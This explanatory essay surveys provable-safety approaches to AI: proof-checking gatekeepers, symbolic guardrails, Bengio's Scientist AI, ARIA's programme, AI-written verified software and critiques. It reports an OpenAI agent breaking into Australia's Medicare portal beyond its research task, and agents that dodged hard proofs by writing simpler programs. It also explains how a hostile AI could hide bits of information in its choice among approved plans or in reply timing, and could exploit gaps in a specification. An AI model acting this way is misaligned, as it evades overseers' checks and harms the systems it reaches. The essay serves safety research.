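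Earlier proposals for confining a powerful AI system mostly limited its channels to the outside world, for example by only letting it answer questions. An answer can still be dangerous, so the gatekeeper examines the content of every output. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the AI system that searches for proofs could learn from mathematics and computer science alone. It would then know little about people or the world and have few opportunities to influence them. Guarantees that expire also make the search for proofs easier, because it is easier to show that a plan is safe for the next hour than for the next decade.

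A much simpler relative of the gatekeeper already works. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tests "symbolic guardrails", ordinary code that checks an AI agent's proposed action against written rules and blocks it if it breaks one. Without them, agents broke rules that code could enforce in 20 to 78 percent of their runs, depending on the model and the task. The guardrails made such violations impossible by design. They did not make the agents less useful, and on some tasks the agents did significantly better. These guardrails need no world model because they restrict what an agent may do, not what happens afterwards. They can cap a refund at £50, for example, but they cannot enforce a rule against bankrupting the shop, because that would require predicting the effects of the agent's actions.

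The full gatekeeper has to judge consequences, so its guarantee depends mostly on its world model. The checker can be small and the AI system can be untrustworthy, but the gatekeeper will approve any plan that is safe in the model, even if it is dangerous in reality. A capable system that searches millions of plans for the most profitable one may find such a plan even if it isn't looking for flaws in the model, because an action often looks better than it is when the model has overlooked one of its downsides.

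### Proofs in software and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want proofs throughout society's infrastructure, from AI programs down to the chips that run them. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets some specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Early applications proved modest properties, such as that a program never confuses one type of data with another. Tegmark and Omohundro would like to use the same mechanism to prove that an AI system never lies, escapes or invents a biological weapon.

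Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Neural networks are very good at the first task because they can learn by making many small adjustments. But Tegmark and Omohundro consider them too messy to verify, so they expect that the finished product would usually not be a neural network. A second AI system would use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's inner parts produce its behaviour, to work out what the trained network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. People would keep control of the specification and the proof checker, and AI would do the rest.

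The proofs would be far too long for people to find by hand. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so it helps to divide a problem. A proof that is 40 binary digits long is one of 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. If a programmer can split the problem into two parts that each need 20 digits, there are only

2²⁰ + 2²⁰ ≈ 2 million

candidates to search. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon overtake people at finding proofs. AI now finds proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades, so this part of the plan looks much more realistic than it did. They did not predict the same progress in deciding what to prove. They postponed requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and recommended starting with clearer ones, for example that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

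The hardware would enforce the rules. A chip would not run any program that lacked a valid proof, and secure components in drones or DNA synthesizers would check every action against a specification before allowing it. Tegmark and Omohundro call these components "provable contracts", and other contracts would govern how people could change them. If someone opened the device to get around the check, sensors would detect it and erase the cryptographic keys the device needed to work. In Tegmark and Omohundro's main example, terrorists want to use AI to design and release a deadly virus. The design program would not output a virus without a proof that it was harmless, the synthesizer would not make the deadly virus, and the drones would not take off to spread it.

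Tegmark and Omohundro call such guarantees the only path to controllable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way. This is correct for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof. For a drone or a laboratory, the argument also depends on how accurately the axioms model the physical world.

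This proposal depends mainly on hardware and its universal adoption. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for a global industry standard, but any country that ignored it could gain an advantage, a problem von Neumann warned of with worldwide bans. Some parts of the proposal would be useful without universal adoption. For example, a laboratory that buys a synthesizer that provably cannot make smallpox is safer regardless of what its neighbours buy.

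### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would replace the proof about each action with an honest estimate of its risk. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world but has no goals in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. When another AI agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and a guardrail would block the action if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch.

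In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain what "no goals" means here. They say that agency depends on intelligence, the ability to act and being directed at a goal, each of which comes in degrees. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

A single estimate of risk could be dangerously wrong, so the guardrail has to consider theories that are less likely but predict a higher chance of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the candidate theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Suppose that, given the evidence, one theory has a 98 percent chance of being correct and predicts a 0.1 percent chance of harm from some action. A second theory has a 2 percent chance of being correct and predicts a 50 percent chance of harm. The weighted average is about 1.1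 percent, so a guardrail that applied a 5 percent limit to the average would allow the action.

Bengio and colleagues instead multiply each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, then adopt the prediction of the theory with the largest result. Here the results are about 0.001 for the first theory and 0.01 for the second, so the guardrail uses the second theory's figure of 50 percent and blocks the action. If the second theory had only a 0.05 percent chance of being correct, its result would be 0.00025, and the guardrail would use the first theory's prediction. The method therefore keeps far-fetched theories from blocking every action.

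With enough data, the figure chosen in this way is provably at least as high as the risk according to the true theory. The simplest version of the proof assumes that observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, and that the true theory is among the candidates from the beginning, with a probability above zero. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The method does not require a formal definition of harm, but the system needs data that contain information about harm.

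Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk, which builds up over many actions as it does over von Neumann's long sequence of decisions. The certificate function in the earlier example avoids this problem because it covers the whole future.

None of this helps if the Scientist AI is dishonest, and its makers cannot find out by asking it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is unlikely to produce a dishonest one. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing, which reflects human goals. The Scientist AI would instead learn from data that separate facts from claims. For example, "The bridge is safe" would be recorded as "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe", and the system would have to work out whether the engineer was right.

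The system's developers would also never reward it for the effects of its predictions. Suppose a system forecasts bank failures, and its developers keep whichever version is most accurate after release. They may end up with a version whose forecasts come true because they cause panics. Under the proposed rule, the developers could add the bank failures to the data for a later system, but could not use them to choose between versions of the current one.

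Bengio and colleagues then prove that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

To define *R*, they group the possible predictors according to how well each does on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because a predictor could cause a complicated disaster only by giving many false reassurances that fit together, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for moving towards such a disaster.

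These are reasons rather than measurements, since no one has established a value of *C* or *R* for a real system. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio leads this work, presents the result as a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). But the paper describes its arguments as "semi-formal" and does not include a finished method for separating facts from claims. It also does not cover misuse, the safety of any agent that people build around the predictor, or honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. Even an honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.

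The guarantee depends mostly on *C*, and whether *C* holds depends on how the developers behave. The rule against rewarding consequences forbids them to pick the version of the system that customers like best, or the one whose advice made the most money. Companies routinely make such choices, and no theorem can stop a developer from doing so under commercial pressure, so somebody would have to keep monitoring how the company trains its predictor.

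## What have the guarantee programmes built so far?

The guarantee programmes have so far built mostly verified software, much of it with the help of AI. Nobody has yet built a gatekeeper that governs a frontier AI system.

Reports of progress often mix up three claims. One is that an AI system has written a program along with a proof that the program is correct. Another is that engineers have built a proven limit that stops an AI system from doing certain things, whatever it tries. The most ambitious is that someone has proved how the AI system itself behaves, by proving something about its neural network. The UK agency ARIA set out in 2024 to make progress on all three, and by 2026 it was concentrating on software.

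### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis divided the work into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. Critics said nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, so one strand would build tools for experts to write world models and specifications. A machine-learning strand would train a controller with a proven limit on its probability of failure and show, in simulation, that it outperformed controllers without such a limit. An applications strand would put such a system into service, because critics expected businesses to prefer ordinary AI.

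Dalrymple also hoped to change international politics. If scientists agreed that AI with guarantees was feasible, governments and companies might agree to run the most powerful systems only with such guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified model, their agreement depended on how long everyone would have to hold back and how much they would earn in the meantime. In the thesis, Dalrymple aimed for a path that took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI.

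ARIA (2025) planned to spend up to £1 million on a first phase for as many as five teams, then give one organisation a grant of £18 million for the whole machine-learning strand. It cancelled the grant that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to produce would probably arrive "soon by default". Dalrymple also thought ARIA would more likely than not have funded none of the applicants.

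That is a good reason not to pay for specialised AI that writes proofs, but a weaker reason to stop trying to train controllers that are easy to verify, since general AI models have become much better at writing proofs but no easier to verify.

In the programme's new May 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA gives a related reason on its programme page. The programme had worked on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which proved wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems placed behind it, so once anyone can use a powerful model without one, it makes more sense to strengthen whatever the model might attack.

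ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and in May 2026 offered £20 million for work on cybersecurity. Three to six teams would use AI to build and verify important software, and an independent team would try to break it every eight weeks. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that defenders can gain an advantage against attacks made purely by sending data to a program. Such an attack needs an input that makes the program do something its designers did not intend, and if a proof rules out all such behaviour, no such input exists. The argument does not cover phishing, badly configured systems or tampering by suppliers. The attacks it does cover account for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, according to an estimate ARIA cites.

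The first cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, but ARIA has not yet announced the successful teams. Applicants in a later round would hear the outcome on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

The older strands have so far produced research rather than working systems. ARIA lists 22 theory projects; 15 were active in August 2026 and seven had closed. Together they are meant to define a set of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In May, the programme was still aiming to deliver this set. One active project, at the University of Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates, the technique that can put an upper limit on a machine's chance of ever overheating. In the applications strand, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the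 processes. It is now working with companies to test tools. The original goal was to have a real operation running under a quantitative guarantee, and ARIA has not reported one. The programme ends in late 2027.

### The falling cost of proof

Dalrymple was right that AI would make proofs take much less work. The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, MIT's 6,657-line teaching kernel, in 102 days. Even if both worked every day, that is about seven person-months, or one thirty-fifth of the time seL4 took.

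AI is only part of the reason. The two are experts in verifying this kind of software, and they could use Iris, a logic for programs that run in parallel, which did not exist when the seL4 team finished in 2009. The figure also leaves out the agents' computing time. But xv6 was a harder target in some ways. Unlike seL4, it was not designed with a proof in mind, and its proof covers eight processor cores working at once instead of one, as well as interrupts and power failures at any moment.

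The result is about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel. A program called Rocq checks them all.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to decide what to prove. They planned the framework, helped to design the intermediate specifications and wrote prompts totalling about three times the length of their paper. Their main theorem concerns what appears on the screen. For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. To prove this, they had to show that the boot code, the file system and much else work correctly. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, or that one program can't spy on another.

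AI agents have also verified some of the tools that verification relies on. Faulty tools caused some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems in 2017. Many verifiers pass difficult questions to a solver, a large program such as Microsoft's z3, and accept its answers without checking them. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote small verified programs that check the solver's evidence. One of them runs as fast as the fastest unverified checker. These programs let users of the verifier Verus stop trusting z3, at least for the software packages in the study.

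Mathematics provides the most striking evidence that proofs are becoming easier to find. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), reports that about 45 percent of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proofs that a computer can check. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches.

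Length is not much of a barrier either. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) lists a 91,000-line verified library on the gaps between prime numbers and a 986,000-line body of formal economics that language models generated.

If AI can find checkable proofs of results that mathematicians had been unable to prove, finding the proof may not be the hardest part of verifying a battery controller. Mathematicians usually start from a statement whose meaning they already agree on, but an engineer has to write a new specification for each product.

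### Software that AI writes and proves

In tests, AI's success rate at producing verified software varies widely with the task and with who writes the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs in Dafny, Lean or Verus (which works with Rust), whose tools check such proofs. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave agents whole projects with several interdependent files. The agents had to write every required function and prove that the code met every specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied two systems in which AI also has to write the specification.

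| Task | Who wrote the specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single programs (Bursuc and colleagues) | The benchmark supplied it | Verified 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean |
| 43 whole projects in Lean (Ye and colleagues) | People, or AI with people reviewing | The best agent completed 27 |
| Short Python exercises (Vempaty and colleagues) | AI, where there was one | The verifier accepted 99.1 percent, but only 1.9 percent of those had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement |
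| Programming problems in Rust (Vempaty and colleagues) | An AI agent | 7.8 percent of attempts succeeded from start to finish |
| The xv6 kernel (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Two researchers, with help from AI | Verified in full |

The figures for single programs are more than a year old, and models have improved since. Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny test rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. That test is easier because the program already exists and the model only has to add the hints the verifier needs. The 96 percent counts a task as solved if any of several models solved it. The best single model solved about 89 percent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

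Whole projects are harder because a change in one file can break proofs in another. Ten of the 43 projects were too hard for every agent that Ye and colleagues tried. The agents tended to tackle each specification separately, without first proving general facts they could reuse. On easier projects, though, they often avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specification.

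People had reviewed every specification in these projects, but some still contained mistakes. Ye and colleagues found several by letting agents submit a different kind of proof, showing that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference program was wrong. AI can therefore help check specifications as well as programs, although this method cannot detect a specification that can be met but describes the wrong behaviour.

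The 99.1 percent in the table is the most misleading number, because about 95 percent of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what they should return. The verifier checked that these programs would finish and avoid certain basic errors, but not that they gave the right answers. The system's prompt had not asked for such statements, so this was not a failure of the AI model. In the Rust system, which Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, one agent writes a specification and a filter rejects any proof that ignores it. On two sets of problems, 11 and 15 percent of the programs that got through still failed ordinary tests.

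A correct program may be useless if its specification leaves out speed. The agents in *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming problems of medium difficulty, but only six of these passed the original tests. Of the rest, 44 took too long and two used too much memory.

AI has nevertheless produced at least one substantial verified version of software that people use every day. Ten agents translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved it correct, according to a post on the site kirancodes. The main theorem, which Lean (2026) reproduces in a presentation, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, as long as the data fit within a size limit. A program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it matters that the Lean version also passed zlib's tests. Bowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code*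 that the post's author tested the program with random inputs and help from Claude, and found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the verified code. Regehr's group had found much the same pattern in CompCert.

Most AI-written software has no proof of correctness. Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, but Lean's chief architect pointed out that AI could not yet prove the compiler correct (de Moura, 2026, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*). The xv6 proof, completed several months later, suggests that such a task may now be possible, though it also needed two experts for over three months.

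### Limits around an AI system

A proof about ordinary code can guarantee limits on what an AI system does, provided the system has to act through that code. The proof does not depend on how the AI model works, so it applies to models of any size.

The xv6 theorem includes a limit of this kind. A user can run any unverified program in a sandbox, and the program cannot corrupt the kernel or modify any files except those it received already open. This holds even if the program is a hostile AI agent. However, the program can print anything on the screen until the next restart, and it might persuade a person reading the screen to do something the sandbox prevents it from doing.

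Symbolic guardrails and the verified compartments in DARPA's helicopter are the same kind of limit. ARIA's cybersecurity call also covers the software that runs AI models, so some of its teams may build limits for frontier systems.

Choosing a limit that prevents the harm without blocking the work is harder. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal needed the web for its assigned research, so a proven ban on network access would have stopped both the breach and the research. A finer rule would have to distinguish reading an agency's public pages from exploiting a weakness in its website.

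These limits all apply to files, messages and commands. Nobody has demonstrated a gatekeeper that limits physical consequences, such as power cuts, while a frontier AI system runs a real operation. ARIA has cancelled the grants that would have funded an attempt.

### Proofs about neural networks

To prove something about an AI system itself, a verifier has to establish how its network behaves for every input of some kind. Many networks consist largely of simple units that add up their inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Consider a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two such units. It calculates

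max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

which is never more than 1. A crude verifier works out the range of each unit separately. Each unit can reach 1, so it concludes only that the sum is at most 2. If it considers positive and negative values of *x* separately, one unit is always zero and the sum is at most 1. The two cases together prove the tighter limit.

Each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers therefore use better methods to calculate the ranges and split into cases only when necessary.

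Each network in ACAS Xu, an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. One was that a particular output stays below a set value whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. This guarantee is useful because it covers a whole range of flight conditions.

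Researchers have compared their tools since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where each tool must prove a property or find an input that breaks it. α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with case splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. Many of the properties concern image classifiers, and the usual one is that no small change to a given picture will change its label. If a picture has 3,072 colour values and each may move by up to two steps in either direction, there are up to 5³⁰⁷² altered pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The proof covers all of them, but it does not apply to a different photograph.

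The competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but most of its networks are far smaller. Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as that classifier. Stating what to prove is an even greater difficulty than scale. "The label stays the same" is easy to write formally, but nobody knows how to do that for "the answer does not help anyone make a weapon".

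Researchers have produced stronger proofs for tiny versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. They also found shorter proofs based on how the network works, much as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, but the shortest ones guaranteed much less accuracy than the network had, because small unexplained errors added up.

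ARIA's machine-learning strand would have trained capable networks to be easier to verify. Ammann now accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. In the new thesis, AI would instead learn a certificate function, like the one for the overheating machine. To check the certificate, a verifier must still establish bounds on what the controller might do in every state. This becomes harder as the network grows, which favours small controllers. A frontier model could help to design a small controller and find its certificate without running the grid itself.

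## Where do guarantees fail?

The guarantee programmes have had most of their success with software, because engineers can describe software exactly. Critics doubt that anyone can write specifications and world models good enough for proofs about what an AI system does to people, crops or power lines. Some argue that such proofs are mathematically impossible. The programmes also face a political problem, because developers who don't want proofs can build systems without them.

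### What counts as harmless DNA?

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that laboratory machines that build DNA to order should not run without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds singles out this proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis and likes formal verification, but he thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists still do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

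Even complete knowledge would not be enough, because someone would still have to decide which harms count. For example, a sequence that cannot hurt people might destroy wheat.

In a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro replied that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can make nothing else. He said the plan had never been for a machine to work out which sequences are safe. Hatfield-Dodds had read the 2023 paper fairly, since it does ask for proofs of safety, but the narrower version is much more practical because the machine only has to compare sequences with a list. The board would have the hard job of judging whether each new sequence that researchers want is harmful.

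Ammann suggests a test that could handle new sequences. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. With 10 viral proteins and about 3,000 surface proteins, there would be about 30,000 pairs to check, which is far less work than simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is not yet possible. Even if it were, passing the test would show only that the virus cannot infect people, which is a narrower claim than that the DNA is harmless.

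Software has a similar problem. Engineers can specify that nobody may read a server's passwords without permission, but specifying that an AI agent must never damage anyone else's server is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its Medicare portal only after OpenAI's agent had exploited it, so OpenAI could hardly have listed it in a specification beforehand.

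### How good must the world model be?

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes, argues that proofs will only ever cover "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked the onboard software for certain faults but had proved nothing about the landing itself, which a short circuit could still have ruined. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson puts software at about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

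Dickson adds that even perfect physical laws are no use without data about the starting conditions. In 2024 Google researchers published a map of about one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. An engineer may know that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without knowing its temperature. Such a model, called a *sound overapproximation*, includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. Its starting data can be a range instead of exact values. The proof about the overheating machine likewise became more robust once it allowed for a range of probabilities.

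One of Ammann's examples is less helpful to this case. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber on the bat as three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to play well, but as Ammann notes, nobody has a certified limit on how far the springs differ from real rubber. A model that is usually right is good enough for playing table tennis but not for a guarantee, which needs the model to be right every time.

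Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. A model can be sound but so cautious that nothing follows from it, as when it allows for any outcome. Physics sets useful limits on a power grid, such as the most current a line can carry, but nobody knows a comparable limit on what a crowd might do after reading a message.

Ammann largely accepts this. She recommends guarantees for well-understood fields that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what one individual does. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood fields when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about AI in general when asked why guarantees matter. He grants that different people often make the two claims. Ammann's position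 is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people use AI for.

Dickson also accused advocates of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe corrected him, noting that the 2024 proposal allows specifications that state an acceptable probability of harm.

Dickson also objects that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simple backup controller is ready to take over. Suppose a grid's reserve must never fall below 10 minutes. The AI controller can use at most 5 minutes of reserve at each step, and after a switch the backup can lose at most 2 more before it starts to refill the reserve. If the AI may act only when at least 17 minutes remain, its action leaves at least 12, and at least 10 remain if the backup takes over. This requires no proof about the AI's long-term plans. But the 5-minute and 2-minute limits come from a world model,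 so someone should keep checking them against the real grid.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks such monitoring is an excellent idea but says it "would be entirely pointless" for anyone who believed in the guarantee. The second claim goes too far, because a monitor can detect when one of the guarantee's assumptions fails, for example when the AI uses six minutes of reserve in a single step.

### When reading memory changes it

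Even proofs about software depend on a model of the hardware. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed that repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the rows beside it. This fault, now known as rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write to. A proof that the program cannot do this may be logically valid, but it assumes that memory cells never affect each other.

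The fault was also common. The team found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules it tested, including every module made in 2012 and 2013, according to its later summary, *RowHammer* (2016). Newer chips were more vulnerable because manufacturers had packed smaller cells closer together.

Attackers can use rowhammer against AI systems. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first rowhammer attack on the memory of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. The flipped bits reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80 percent. Nvidia told owners to switch on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair mistakes. Error correction provides a small formal guarantee. A common type of code can repair any one flipped bit in a block of data and detect any two, but the guarantee does not cover three.

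In August 2026, four researchers at the University of Toronto published an attack that gets past error correction on four Nvidia workstation cards, as reported in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The attack lets an ordinary program take full control of the host computer. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the four, warns in University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* that weaknesses in these chips can affect the security of the whole computing system.

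Omohundro proposes dealing with physical faults by stating what an attacker can do and proving security against that. If attackers can use only the intended digital channels, he says, proofs about software are enough. If they can also attack the device physically, engineers need a model of the device and proofs that go beyond today's practice. Rowhammer fits this division badly, because the attacker sends only ordinary digital requests but the damage is physical. Engineers who know about the fault can add it to the model. For example, they could design memory that counts how often a program reads each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows in time, then prove that the count never passes a safe limit. They would still have to find that limit by experiment, and someone writing a proof in 2010 would have had no reason to include it.

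Dickson asks how a buyer can know that the hardware they have matches the hardware in the proof, since the machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Ammann would use cryptographic signatures to tie each certificate to a particular system, but she agrees that people would also need untampered hardware.

### Proof against a capable adversary

Omohundro argues that critics have the logic backwards, because a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to have weaknesses that a powerful AI system could exploit. If a program has 1,000 flaws and testers find 99 percent of them, ten remain, and an attacker needs only one. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Ammann adds that guarantees do not obviously need more doubtful assumptions than the alternatives do.

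A capable adversary makes the gaps in a proof more dangerous. Design rules for bridges work well partly because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could probably find a design that met every rule and still collapsed. A hostile AI system could search for the same kind of gap in a specification.

An AI system could also hide a message in its choice of answer. If 1,024 plans for running a factory all pass the check, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter points out that the time it takes to reply could carry information too. Most practical problems also have many good solutions, so designers would have to narrow the question until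 it had only one.

Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old. By December 2026, the verified xv6 kernel had shown how much AI can help with software, but Hatfield-Dodds already favoured verified software and doubted only that it could replace other work on AI safety. No one has yet produced such a demonstration for physical effects. This fits Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs well before it helped with models and specifications.

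### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that people sometimes cite as proof that AI safety is impossible. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, such as never sending a password. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

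*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains why no algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every program. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker and wanted to know whether some harmless program ever stops. They could write a new program that runs the harmless one and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when the harmless one stops, so the checker would reveal whether any given program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

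But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, not proofs about particular programs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can verify a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

A checker that must handle any program must therefore sometimes be wrong, run forever, or answer "don't know". Dalrymple's gatekeeper treats "don't know" as a refusal, so it will reject some safe plans, which makes it less useful but no less safe. Designers can make these rejections less frequent by building systems that are easier to verify, as Omohundro recommends.

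In the paper CSER was answering, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues also argued that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as part of its work, so its safety would depend on the safety of those programs. CSER replied that engineers could build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That looks harder now that AI agents routinely write and run code. But a sandbox like the one in xv6 can stop a program from changing protected files without predicting what the program will do.

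Real computers have finite memories, so in principle someone could check every state, and Rice's theorem would not apply. In practice there are too many states to check, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them, a number with 2,467 digits.

### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties as they define them:

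- A system is *safe* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer.
- A system is *trusted* if people accept, as an established assumption, that it is safe.
- A system is *general* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that the system, *A*, always replies and always gives the same reply to the same question. *A* judges whether programs stop. Suppose a program, *G*, runs *A* on the question of whether *G* itself stops. If *A* replies that *G* stops, *G* runs forever. If *A* gives any other reply, *G* stops at once. *A* would be wrong if it replied that *G* stops, so if *A* is safe, it gives some other reply and *G* stops. This argument gives anyone who trusts *A* a short proof that *G* stops. *A* can never give that answer, so it is not general.

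Trust matters because the person's proof uses the safety of *A* as a premise. An honest person can be in the same position as *A*. Suppose Ada never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer no to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. Everyone who trusts her then knows that the correct answer is "no", which Ada cannot say, but this does not make them more intelligent than her. Panigrahy and Sharan likewise do not claim that people reason better than machines in general. They note that developers could build a new system that gets *G* right, but that it would have its own version of *G*.

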